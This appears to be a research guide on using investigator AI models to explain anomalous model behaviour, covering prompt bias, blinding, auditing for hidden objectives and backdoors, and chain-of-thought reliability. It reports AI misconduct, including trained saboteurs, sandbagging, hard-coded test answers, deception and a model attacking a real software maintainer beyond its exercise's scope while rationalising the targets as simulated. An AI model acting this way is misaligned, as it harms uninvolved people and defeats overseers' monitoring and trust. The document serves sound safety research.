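A safety researcher could easily write a prompt of this kind in good faith. For example, "What is the largest share of the improvement that the new training could plausibly explain?" sounds like a request for an upper bound, but it is also an instruction to the investigator model to search for the analysis most favourable to the training. The resulting number may later appear in a report without the words "largest" and "could".

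Requests for harsh criticism distort answers too. Balani and Panda gave a model summaries of an experiment, each with one of four results: a real effect, an apparent effect that a confounding factor explained, a well-supported null, or a null from a study too small to settle the question. They paired each result with four prompts and collected 30 responses per combination, 480 in all. A judge model given the correct interpretation marked whether each response got it wrong.

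The model misread the real effect in none of 30 responses to a neutral prompt, but in 29 of 30 when the prompt told it to be as critical as possible and look only for flaws. It argued that the sample was small or the results were suspiciously uniform, and concluded that the effect might not be trustworthy, though it didn't invent numbers. The critical prompt also led to errors in 70 percent of responses about the small study.

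When the prompt asked for signs of a positive result, all 30 responses about the small study contained errors. In most of them, the model didn't flatter the user by claiming an effect, but overcorrected by concluding that there was none, which so little data couldn't establish. Asking for complete honesty worked no better than the neutral prompt. It led to 4 errors in 30 responses about the small study, compared with 1 for the neutral wording, and none on the other three studies.

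The judge's labels are somewhat unreliable. For the real effect under the harsh prompt, it marked nearly every response as both factually wrong and wrong only in tone, although the second label requires a correct conclusion. Such mislabelling still wouldn't easily explain a jump from 0 to 29, since the judge applied the same instructions to both sets of responses. A researcher who asks an investigator model to harshly criticize a finding should check each objection in the reply and ignore the overall verdict.

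### What to show and what to hold back

The material that comes with a question can also suggest an answer. In a companion study, *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex the data and code behind 54 published papers and asked them to reproduce 221 results. Ten of the results were impossible to reproduce because data or code were missing, and the correct answer was to report this. The researchers ran each agent three times, so each made 30 attempts at these ten tasks.

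| What the agent received | Claude Code: correct on impossible tasks | Codex: correct on impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 100% | 100% |
| Data, code and the published paper | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| All of these, and an instruction to prefer results that match the paper | 70.0% | 60.0% |

When the agents went wrong, they typically took the number from the paper and presented it as their own result. Alizadeh and colleagues report that the instruction lowered Claude Code's accuracy from 100 to 70 percent, but that comparison combines the effects of the paper and the instruction. The middle row shows that the paper alone caused the drop, and adding the instruction made no clear further difference. Codex remained fairly accurate with the paper alone but did badly when the instruction was added.

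A researcher's own theory, or a draft containing the expected result, could have the same effect on an investigator model as the published paper had on these agents. Withholding such material has a drawback, because context also helps with legitimate work. Codex failed to produce any answer on 17.8 percent of all tasks without the paper and 12.2 percent with it. A sensible but untested compromise is to describe the experiment fully but withhold the theory until the investigator model has produced its candidate explanations. The researcher can then add the theory as another candidate.

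Names and labels also give the model information. On a different set of reproduction tasks, both agents got every answer right when they could see the papers' titles and authors. Without them, Claude Code got 88.9 percent and Codex 76.5 percent. Much of Codex's decline came from runs that failed outright, but Claude Code's runs almost never failed, so it had probably been getting some answers by recognising the paper. In pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues, some models also recited the published finding about referees instead of analysing the data. An investigator model that sees the name of a well-known benchmark or studied model may likewise repeat what people have written about it.

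The choice between raw transcripts and summaries is harder, because none of these studies gave the same model both. Each summary that Balani and Panda used included a flag for whether the effect had survived a check on response length. When the flag showed that it hadn't, the model didn't misreport the result in any of 120 responses, whichever prompt it was given. Balani and Panda attribute this resistance to the confound in the data, but the flag may have contributed, since it nearly stated the answer. A summary with the sentence "the model became evasive after the tool error" also gives the investigator model a conclusion. If that conclusion is wrong, a model that sees only the summary can't discover the error.

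A model given raw transcripts can check what happened in each run. Bertran and colleagues gave their auditor the complete record of each run for this reason, after models in pilot runs confidently reported results they had made up. When transcripts are too long to read in full, the model needs a summary. The safest kind is probably a table of counts produced by code, such as messages, tool calls, errors and refusals per run, along with a random sample of full transcripts. If the researcher picks passages that seem telling, the model will pick up the researcher's theory from the selection, even if the prompt never mentions it.

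### Hiding which condition is which

Clinical trials often keep the people who assess patients from knowing who received the drug, a practice called *blinding*. A researcher can blind an investigator model in the same way by showing it two batches of transcripts without revealing which came from the new version. Someone replaces the version names with "A" and "B", assigned by coin toss, and removes file paths, dates and any system prompt that would identify the version. The investigator model gives its final description of how the batches differ before the researcher reveals which is which.

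Blinding matters most when the model links a difference to a cause. If the researcher tells a model that batch B had extra safety training, it can interpret a polite refusal as caution and a blunt one as firmness, and attribute both to the training. Without that label, it has to describe the transcripts themselves, for instance that refusals are more frequent in B and the reasons given are shorter. The researcher can check that description against the held-out transcripts and only then consider how the training might explain it.

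Allen and Peterson blinded part of their own study in this way. Before GPT-5.2 classified the responses, they removed everything that could reveal which model or prompt had produced them. A research assistant, also blinded, independently coded 46 responses, and the effect sizes matched in over 97 percent of cases. That shows blind classification can be accurate, but without an unblinded comparison, the study doesn't show how much bias the blinding prevented. Using blinding to explain anomalies is therefore still a proposal. The transcripts themselves may also reveal the condition. To check whether the blinding worked, researchers can ask the investigator model at the end, in several fresh sessions, to guess which batch is which.

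### Reversing the result

The reversal check tests whether the investigator model would have explained the opposite result just as readily. Suppose a model's refusals of harmless requests rose from 6 to 12 percent after safety training, and the investigator model answers that the training made that model more cautious. The researcher then describes the same experiment in a fresh session, but says that refusals fell from 12 to 6 percent. If the investigator model answers with equal confidence that the training taught the other model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then its first answer was no evidence about the cause.

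The check is more demanding when the investigator model has transcripts to read. In that case, the researcher swaps the version labels on the two batches and leaves the text unchanged. A model that works from the transcripts should notice that the batch with more refusals now has the wrong label, or at least apply its explanation to the other version. If it instead finds passages in the swapped batches to support the original explanation, the label was influencing how it read the transcripts.

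A check like this has indirect support. Balani and Panda report that *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judge models on positively and negatively worded versions of the same question. Some contradicted themselves in as many as 66 percent of cases, and the judges gave conflicting reasons depending on the wording. Nobody seems to have tested whether explanations of anomalies that survive a reversal are more often true, so this check is a proposal too.

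A true explanation can fail this test when the investigator model was given only a score, because training can either raise or lower refusal rates and the model cannot tell from a summary that the result was reversed. That failure shows only that the researcher must get evidence from somewhere else. A false explanation can pass if the model has a strong prior belief about which way the effect should go, because the model will then object to the reversed result as unfamiliar, whatever the transcripts contain. A single refusal to explain the reversed result could be chance, so several sessions in each direction are better than one.

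Both checks lose their value if the researcher keeps rewording the prompt until the preferred explanation passes. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that a researcher can run an analysis on a released model, look at the result and revise the analysis as often as they like before "registering" a plan. It proposes committing to the analysis in advance and running it on the next model released. A researcher who needs to explain an anomaly this week usually can't wait that long, but can settle the wording on a few old transcripts of anomalies whose cause is already known, then use it unchanged on the new ones.

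## Collecting candidate explanations from transcripts and outputs

After wording the question and setting aside some transcripts for testing, the researcher can start collecting candidate explanations. An investigator model can read one transcript closely, a judge model can label hundreds of transcripts for the same feature, or several models working in sequence can compare the outputs of two systems and list the differences. All three methods quickly produce plausible candidates, but these often don't include the true cause in tests where experimenters planted it and so know the right answer.

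### Asking about a single transcript

The researcher first chooses which transcripts to show the investigator model. Dubois and colleagues suggest sampling passes as well as failures, and including runs that hit a token limit, succeeded suspiciously fast, or failed an easy task when the model had solved harder ones. Such a sample can help researchers find possible explanations, but they shouldn't use it to estimate how common a behavior is.

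One suggestion is to look for the point where the run departed from a known correct solution, called the "critical juncture". The researcher can then ask what might have caused the departure. Requiring the model to cite a message number for every claim helps, because models sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript.

Even recent models often fail to find the step where a run went wrong. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, transcripts of failed runs by teams of agents and asked which step had caused the failure. The models named the right step 43 to 52 percent of the time on runs averaging nine steps, and 25 to 39 percent of the time on runs averaging 29 steps. The percentages imply test sets of only about 63 and 28 runs, so the differences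 between models mean little, but all five did worse on the longer runs.

Real investigations often involve much longer transcripts. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs in which the decisive error came a median of 48 steps before the end. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of five existing methods found the exact step where the error occurred 13.2 percent of the time. A new method, which organises the records and the instructions that agents hand to one another, reached 24.1 percent.

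Incomplete transcripts make the task even harder. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 220 failed runs in full, including each agent's inputs and the system's configuration. An agent that could search these records found the decisive step 30 percent of the time, but only 17 percent of the time without the inputs and configuration. Letting the agent rerun the system from suspected steps raised its success rate only from 30 to 33 percent. A researcher who pastes only the studied model's messages into a chat window therefore leaves out much of the useful evidence.

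Some errors in these tests are disagreements about what counts as the cause. Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a later fact-checking agent lets it through, they blame the checker. An investigator model that blames the first agent gets no credit, though its answer would be useful to someone repairing the system. Expert annotators also disagreed about the decisive step. Their independent labels had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The search agent did much better at naming the responsible component, which it got right 66 percent of the time, so an answer such as "the planning agent went wrong" deserves more trust than "step 14 went wrong".

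### Scanning many transcripts

One transcript can suggest a cause but can't show how common it is. Dubois and colleagues describe a seven-step procedure for analysing a whole collection of transcripts and illustrate it with the hacking evaluation in which scores were unexpectedly low. They use *scanner* to mean any automated method of detecting a pattern in transcripts, from a keyword search to a judge model.

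| Step | In the hacking example |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | Check whether anything made the scores misleading |
| 2. Organise the logs | Discard incomplete runs and put 1,247 transcripts from four models in a database |
| 3. Explore | Read low-scoring transcripts, notice refusals, try a keyword search |
| 4. Narrow the question | Go from "Why did the agent fail?" to "Did it fail because it refused?" and list signs of refusal |
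| 5. Build a scanner | Write a prompt that tells a judge model how to classify each transcript |
| 6. Validate the scanner | Compare the judge model's labels with a researcher's |
| 7. Use the results | Count refusals for each model |

The keyword search looked for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few refusals, but the researchers also found transcripts with clear refusals and no obvious keywords. Models refuse in many ways, and the wording varies between generations. Someone who stopped at the keyword count could have concluded that refusals were rare and dropped a good candidate explanation. Judge models miss things too, as in AISI's review of hacking transcripts, so Dubois and colleagues recommend running several kinds of scanner and reading the transcripts on which they disagree.

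Their judge model sorted transcripts into four categories: no refusal, partial refusal (the model objects but makes progress), indirect refusal (it avoids the task without saying so) and critical refusal (it never attempts the task). They had to revise the prompt because the judge model sometimes continued the hacking challenge instead of grading it. A judge model then achieved an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting refusals on a validation set that one researcher had labelled by hand. A high F1 score means that the judge flagged nearly all the refusals and little else.

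The validation also exposed a gap in the definitions. Some models had given up on a challenge, claiming that it was unsolvable or that the software environment was broken. The researchers decided to count giving up on a supposedly unsolvable challenge as an indirect refusal. This makes sense if the claim is false, but some challenges really are unsolvable, and a model that correctly reported this would also count as refusing. A fault in the evaluation would then appear in the results as a trait of the model.

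A validated judge model counts refusals reliably, but the count doesn't show that refusals lowered the scores, since models might refuse mostly on challenges they would have failed anyway. A judge model with fixed categories also can't identify causes outside them. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding an "other" category with a written explanation, so the judge model can report something nobody thought to look for.

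### Comparing two models

If the anomaly is a difference between two versions of a model, the researcher can compare their outputs directly. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested a method with five steps:

1. Both models answer the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots.
2. A language model reads each pair of answers and lists the differences.
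3. A program groups differences with similar meanings into clusters.
4. A language model summarises each cluster in one sentence, such as "Model A uses more tables than Model B". The sentence names whichever model most of the differences in the cluster point to.
5. A judge model checks each sentence on 500 held-out prompts.

For each held-out prompt, the judge model reads both answers and gives a verdict J. The verdict is 1 if the behaviour is stronger in the model that the sentence names, −1 if it is stronger in the other model, and 0 if it appears in neither answer. For a sentence h and n prompts,

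frequency(h) = (number of prompts with J ≠ 0) / n

accuracy(h) = (number of prompts with J = 1) / (number of prompts with J ≠ 0).

Frequency measures how often the behaviour comes up. Accuracy measures how reliably the sentence names the right model when it does.

In one test, the planted cause was training on risky financial advice, which can make a model give harmful advice on other subjects too. The method correctly reported that the trained model, a small version of Qwen, "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful". This behaviour appeared on only 17 of the 500 prompts (a frequency of 3.4 percent), but it came from the trained model every time (an accuracy of 100 percent).

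Earlier work combined the two measures into a single score, which for these verdicts equals frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). The harmful-advice sentence would score 0.034. A sentence about a behaviour that came up on every prompt would get the same score with an accuracy of only 51.7 percent, barely above chance. Ranking candidates by this score could therefore put the finding that matters most for safety low on the list.

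Another test used a version of Google's Gemma trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. The method missed this, as did a rival method that reads a network's activations. Both correctly reported that the trained model gave shorter and less detailed answers, some of them repetitive or incomplete, but these were side effects of the training. Kempf and colleagues found that the model had never stated the assumption in its answers. Few of the prompts were suited to eliciting the behaviour, and even on those it was rare and inconsistent. An investigator model that saw only these answers could have offered many explanations for their brevity, but it would have had no evidence pointing to gender. Better-chosen prompts might have revealed the assumption, but choosing them would have required some idea of what to look for.

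The method also works on models without a planted cause. For two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it reported that the newer one used more tables. A direct check found that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 percent. A correct result of this kind only describes what changed, so the researcher still has to find out why.

### How often the true cause is on the list

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known test with a planted cause, in which the investigators were human. Reward models score a language model's answers during training. The researchers wrote fictional documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores for containing chocolate. They trained a version of Claude on these documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and to hide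 its reason for doing so. It also exploited the other five. Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model.

Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the cause, after 1.5, 10 and 31 researcher-hours. They succeeded by discovering the fictional documents, which made up 0.01 percent of one dataset. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model, and it failed after more than 70 researcher-hours. The organisers asked this team to explain a specific oddity, the model's habit of ending poems with a stanza about the poem itself, but it never named the right cause. Marks and colleagues thought it had too many possibilities to consider. For instance, it couldn't rule out that someone had trained the model directly to show each odd behaviour, while the other teams could see that the training data held no such examples. Its members also came from outside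 Anthropic, so the lack of data may not account for the whole difference.

Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an agent with tools for chatting with the model, searching its training data and reading its activations solved it in 13 percent of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its early ideas. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Both figures may be too high, because Anthropic also used this puzzle while developing the agents.

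Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to admit to it. The behaviours include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and hard-coding the expected answers when a programming problem is impossible. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished every investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any of the ten was right, so the score doesn't measure whether the investigator could tell which guess was correct.

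With chat alone, the list of candidate explanations included the correct one 35.5 percent of the time. The most effective tool, which used a second model to write many passages for the studied model to continue, raised the rate to 58.0 percent. The hardest models to investigate had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. For these models, the rate averaged 22.2 percent across all sets of tools.

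Extra material sometimes made the lists worse. When Haiku could read summaries of 50 conversations from another auditing tool, its success rate fell from 35.5 to 30.9 percent. In runs where it used the summaries, Haiku questioned the studied model about a third as often. In half of these runs, it used its questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised in runs without them. Haiku could also misread summaries that contained the answer. For example, when one model became drastically more peppy as a conversation went on, the summaries described its rising enthusiasm, but Haiku mistook this for sycophancy.

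*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a larger model, GPT-5, could work out what 33 models had learned in a final round of specialised training. With up to 50 exchanges per model, GPT-5 identified the broad subject of the training for 39 percent of them but most of the specifics for only 1 percent. When given information from the models' activations, it identified the broad subject for 91 percent.

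An investigator model may notice the correct explanation but omit it from its final report. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two that had no such training. An automated agent tested the five models and wrote reports on them. Its reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had almost always flagged the sabotage in its summaries of individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other kinds of misbehaviour. A human auditor who read the reports and some of the most suspicious transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours. A researcher who asks a model to summarise a large collection should therefore also read the most extreme transcripts.

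These success rates may not carry over to real anomalies. Minder and colleagues found that training on a single narrow subject leaves unusually clear traces in a network, which could make a planted cause easier to find than a natural one. The models in AuditBench, however, were trained to conceal their behaviour, which could make the planted causes harder to find.

*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a small program that ranks the steps of a failed run by the words and character strings they contain. The program found the faulty step in 91 percent of runs with a planted error but in only 27 percent of one set of natural failures. Other differences between the two sets may explain part of this gap. Runs with planted errors averaged about 6 steps and the natural failures about 27, and the program had far more planted examples to learn from. Even so, the gap is a good reason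 not to expect a success rate on planted errors to hold for natural ones.

### The best of a bad lot

A list of candidate explanations may not include the true one. Bas van Fraassen raised this problem in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) as an objection to *inference to the best explanation*, the practice of believing whichever explanation best accounts for the evidence. People can compare only the explanations they have thought of, so the best of these may be the best of a bad lot, better than its rivals but still false. Believing it therefore requires a further reason to think that the list includes the true explanation, and comparing the candidates with one another can't provide that reason.

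In terms of probability,

P(chosen explanation is true) = P(truth is on the list) × P(choosing it, if it is on the list).

The result cannot exceed the first factor. Even someone with perfect judgment would be right at most 35.5 percent of the time when choosing from Haiku's chat-only lists in AuditBench.

The philosopher Peter Lipton replied that van Fraassen's objection undermines itself. Van Fraassen grants that scientists can reliably rank the explanations they have. But reliable ranking depends on background theories that are mostly true, and scientists arrived at those theories by choosing the best explanation available. Their earlier lists must therefore have contained the truth fairly often. This reply is strong for sciences with a long record of success but weaker for the study of language models, because researchers have few well-tested theories of why models behave as they do,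 and ideas borrowed from human psychology, such as self-preservation, have already misled them several times.

### Improving the list

Researchers can respond to van Fraassen by broadening the list of candidate explanations and leaving room on it for causes nobody has suggested.

Running the investigation several times helps, but varying the method can help more. On one type of model in AuditBench, the chat-only agent discovered a hidden scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. If runs are independent and each has a 1 in 16 chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − (15/16)¹⁰, or about 48 percent. An agent with a tool that has the studied model continue passages of text found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs, so one run with the tool was more likely to succeed than ten without it. A researcher might also vary the evidence, giving one run the transcripts, another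 the grading code, and a third the list of changes to the training data.

Each run should start without access to other runs' candidates, because Haiku explored less when it could read earlier findings. When pooling the results, the researcher should keep every distinct candidate instead of taking a vote, since the true cause may appear only once. Using investigator models from different companies also seems sensible, though none of these tests measured whether different models miss different causes.

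The list of candidate explanations should always include a measurement fault that is specific enough to test, even if earlier checks found none. For example, "the testing tool timed out before slow solutions could finish" is specific enough, but "something was wrong with the evaluation" is too vague. An investigator model that is given only transcripts will probably favour explanations about the studied model, because transcripts contain much more evidence about that model's behaviour than about the grading code.

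If the behaviour looks alarming, the list should also include a benign candidate, one on which the model meant no harm. Three cases show why:

- *A missing instruction.* Gemini 3 Pro had explicit instructions to use only one specified tool, but broke them when the tool was corrupted. This looked like deliberate deception. The behaviour disappeared when a researcher, Singh, added instructions about what to do if the tool didn't work.
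- *A misread document.* DeepSeek R1 underperformed on a maths test after reading documentation about what would happen to its deployment if it scored too well. It could have been hiding its ability to protect itself. In fact, it had often taken the documentation as an instruction to underperform.
- *Poor judgment.* Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would make another model better at maths in general. It often hard-coded the practice problems into the prompt, which looked like cheating. When the researchers made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped.

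The evidence in Kimi's case is weaker than in the other two. The researchers concluded that the model had used poor judgment, but a model that was cheating on purpose might also stop if it had to report on itself every turn. Similar investigations suggest other benign explanations. A model may treat a test as a puzzle to solve by unconventional means, or the wording of the prompt may push it towards drastic action, as in one experiment on blackmail.

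The last entry should be "none of these", so that the list covers every possibility. This entry makes no specific prediction, so no experiment can test it directly, but it becomes more plausible as the other candidates fail. AuditBench required ten guesses from every run, and none of the other tests measured whether investigator models choose "none of these" when they should. It is therefore safer for the researcher to assign its probability than for the model to do so.

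Suppose that lists of candidate explanations made in a certain way include the true one about 40 percent of the time. "None of these" then starts at 60 percent, and the leading candidate might start at 30 percent, with the others sharing the remaining 10. The researcher runs a test that rules out the others and gives exactly the result expected if the leading candidate is true. If an unlisted cause would have produced the same result half the time, the leading candidate is still only 50 percent likely, the same as "none of these".

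## Using the studied model's own stated reasons

The studied model can add candidates to the list as well, because it often states why it did something. Its reasons come from three sources:

- The *chain of thought*, which the model writes during the run. It can influence what happens, because the model rereads its own reasoning when it chooses the next action.
- A *follow-up answer*, which the model gives when someone questions it afterwards in the same conversation. The model can still see the whole run, but the answer comes too late to have caused anything in it.
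- An *outside judgement*, which comes from a fresh copy of the model that reads the transcript as someone else's. The copy has had the same training, but it has no earlier words or actions of its own to defend.

A follow-up answer carries the greatest risk of confabulation, since the model is in much the same position as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers. An outside judgement resembles the guesses of people who never took part in the experiment. If the two agree, the follow-up answer may contain nothing that an outsider couldn't have guessed. (Training a model to predict its own behaviour is a different method, and these three sources don't depend on it.)

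### Why investigators read the chain of thought first

In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues investigated several cases in which models with downloadable weights did something suspicious, such as cheating or deceiving the user. They treat reading the chain of thought as a key first step because it shows how the model interpreted its situation and suggests initial hypotheses. A researcher can read a few runs in an hour and may find a cause nobody would have thought of, such as a document that the model mistook for an instruction.

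A chain of thought doesn't establish why a model acted as it did. A model often mentions five or six considerations before it acts, and the text doesn't show which one mattered. The model may also have been likely to act that way before it wrote any reasons, in which case the reasons didn't cause the choice. And the most important influence may never appear in the text.

The text presented as the studied model's reasoning is sometimes a summary written by another model, which is often all that companies provide. When researchers at the UK AI Security Institute ran simulations with summarised reasoning, between 15 and 45 percent of the transcripts, depending on the model, contained refusals to continue with the task. Järviniemi and colleagues think that the summarising model wrote these refusals because it objected to the material. Someone who saw only the summaries could have reported that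 the studied model had misgivings and went ahead anyway.

### The funding email

One investigation by Singh and colleagues shows how far stated reasons can differ from measured effects. They asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email in which a company based in Myanmar sought money from investors. In the company's documents, the model found a legal review showing that the main client used the product to monitor and target an ethnic minority. Kimi disclosed this in the email in 65 percent of runs, which the researchers counted as whistleblowing. The rate fell to zero when they replaced the surveillance material with mundane content, so something in that material was responsible.

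In its chains of thought, Kimi mentioned many possible motives, including the ethics of surveillance, the legal duty to disclose, harm to investors and the company's reputation. It also noted that nobody would review the email before it went out, which the researchers classed as a condition that made Kimi more willing to act, not as a motive. In runs where it kept quiet, it reasoned that its job was to make the pitch compelling and that disclosure was a matter for the company's leaders. Each set of reasons fits the action that followed, as we would expect whether the reasons caused the action or merely accompanied it.

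The researchers therefore removed the material behind each motive, one at a time, and ran the model again. Without the ethical content, whistleblowing fell from 65 to 35 percent. Removing either the legal concerns or the risk to investors lowered it by only about 10 points, and removing the threat to the company's reputation made almost no difference. Yet ethics was not the motive Kimi cited most often when it justified its actions, so ranking the motives by number of citations would have given the wrong order.

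Ethical grounds don't fully explain Kimi's whistleblowing either. The rate fell close to zero (about 3 percent) only when the researchers removed several motives together. It also depended heavily on who received the email. Kimi disclosed the surveillance in 88 percent of emails to the company's board but in only 29 percent of those to a reporter, 23 percent to a regulator and 11 percent to landlords. A model trying to stop the surveillance should have told the regulator more often. Singh and colleagues conclude that the recipient's financial stake mattered. Perhaps the ethical content had its effect partly because a scandal is bad news for anyone with money in the company. That combination would be hard to find by tallying separate motives in the chain of thought.

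### First person and third person

Another investigation involved a file containing a secret number. The model called an act legitimate far more often when asked about it as its own than when it judged the same act in the third person.

This gap helps to test one innocent explanation, that the instructions were so unclear that the model thought it was allowed to use the file. If so, a fresh copy that reads the same instructions should usually make the same mistake. If the copy instead calls the act illegitimate, a simple misunderstanding becomes less likely. The model still may not have known it was cheating, because a model can apply a rule correctly when asked about it but fail to apply it while busy with a task. A third-person description may also leave out something that made the act look reasonable at the time, so the copy should get the full transcript.

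A follow-up answer may be more lenient because the model tries to stay consistent with what it has already done. Singh and colleagues found a strong case of this in DeepSeek R1. The model deceived the user, which they explained as an attempt to stay consistent with its earlier behaviour in the conversation, behaviour the researchers had written for it. None of the other models they studied did this. A model with that tendency would probably defend almost any act attributed to it, so its defence would be poor evidence of why the act occurred.

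### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity incident provided the most thorough public test of a model's stated reason. The evaluation asked models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It found that in 10 of 122 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 such actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the model's 43 runs included such actions.

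In the most serious run, Mythos 5 targeted the maintainer of a software project unrelated to the exercise. It had first tried permitted methods, but the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route. The maintainer didn't accept the malicious code, and the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

Throughout the run, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas" and reasoned that they were simulated characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the institute's researchers were still unsure how far the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario. If that belief caused the attack, Mythos 5 should stop once it knows the people are real.

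### Replaying the run with better information

Järviniemi and colleagues tested this prediction in simulation. When the text of a run grows too long for a model to handle, software replaces the earlier part with a summary the model has written. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the people had no connection with the exercise, that the internet was live, that these people were out of scope and that an attack would have real consequences.

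They used each edited summary in two ways. In one set of runs, Mythos 5 resumed the task for up to 50 turns, while another model made up the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet. In the other, the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise. (How investigators make such edits and count the results is a subject in itself.)

About four clarifications were enough to make Mythos 5 more likely than not to answer that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, where continuing includes preparing further steps. This result is compatible with a true stopping rate of up to about 11 percent, but not with an explanation on which the facts should have stopped the model most of the time.

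One more edit did change the model's behaviour. The researchers added a section repeating that the people were real and out of scope, and ordering the model not to attack them. The attack then continued in only 3 of 25 runs. The institute considers those three worrying. The other 22 show that Mythos 5 could read the summary and act on a direct order in it, so inattention doesn't explain why the 16 clarifications that the people were real had no effect.

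The original explanation could still hold if Mythos 5 accepted that the maintainer was real when questioned, but persuaded itself otherwise once it was back at work. The researchers checked this by repeating the questions after every turn in the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. As the attack went on, the model stated more often that the maintainer was simulated, but little in the results of its actions supported the change. Claude Opus 5, which judged those results without seeing the model's reasoning, found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, no evidence either way in 6, and evidence for a link in 1.

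The model's stated belief grew stronger during the attack, even though most of the evidence pointed against it. This is hard to explain if the belief originally caused the attack, and easier to explain if the model's commitment to the attack was shaping what it said about its target.

The same gap between answers and actions appeared in other models, though its size depended on the question. In situations where they frequently attacked, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all answered yes when asked whether an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but slight or absent in the rest. An investigator who asked only one of these questions would have reached a different conclusion about half the models depending on which one they chose.

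### Invalid justifications

The institute also examined the arguments Mythos 5 gave for believing the maintainer was simulated. The researchers listed 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid and counted how often each appeared when they asked the model whether the maintainer was real.

| Argument that the maintainer was simulated | Share of Mythos 5's answers | Why the institute rejects it |
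|---|---|---|
| The project contains a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant | 90% | Human programmers use such assistants too |
| The exercise must have a workable solution | 34% | This assumes that attacking the maintainer is the intended solution |
| The dates are in 2026, so the environment must be artificial | 12% | Mythos 5 was released in June 2026 |

Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments per answer than any other model tested, including less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish, but they have no access to the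 training data and call their evidence for this indirect.

The one-sidedness is slightly weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers knew the maintainer was real, and people are quicker to notice a bad argument for a false conclusion than for a true one. They also built their list from arguments they had already seen, which could favour the models that supplied most of them. However, the trend during the attack doesn't depend on the list, and it supports the same conclusion.

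Another problem with relying on the chain of thought is that it often leaves out the reasoning an investigator is looking for. Among runs in which a model continued the attack, the chain of thought explicitly considered harm to real people in only 11 to 57 percent, depending on the model. When a model did consider such harm, it often went on to state that the target or the environment was simulated. In a separate incident, Anthropic found that a monitor would probably have let Mythos 5's behaviour through because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. An investigator model asked to explain such a transcript may likewise just repeat the justification in it.

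### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic replayed the same run separately, also without real internet access. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) gives the main figures from these replays. When replayed from early points in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 percent of the time. This fell to 13 percent when Anthropic inserted a remark about possible harm to real people into the model's earlier reasoning. Once the attack was in progress, the model stopped on its own in 2 percent of replays, and in only 5 percent when the transcript showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic hypothesizes that this reflects a kind of "momentum".

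A thought about real people made a large difference in Anthropic's early replays and none in the institute's, but these results don't conflict. The institute's replays began after Mythos 5 had already taken steps against the maintainer, so they correspond to Anthropic's later replays. Those results agree with the institute's, since a stopping rate of 5 percent would often produce no stops in 25 runs.

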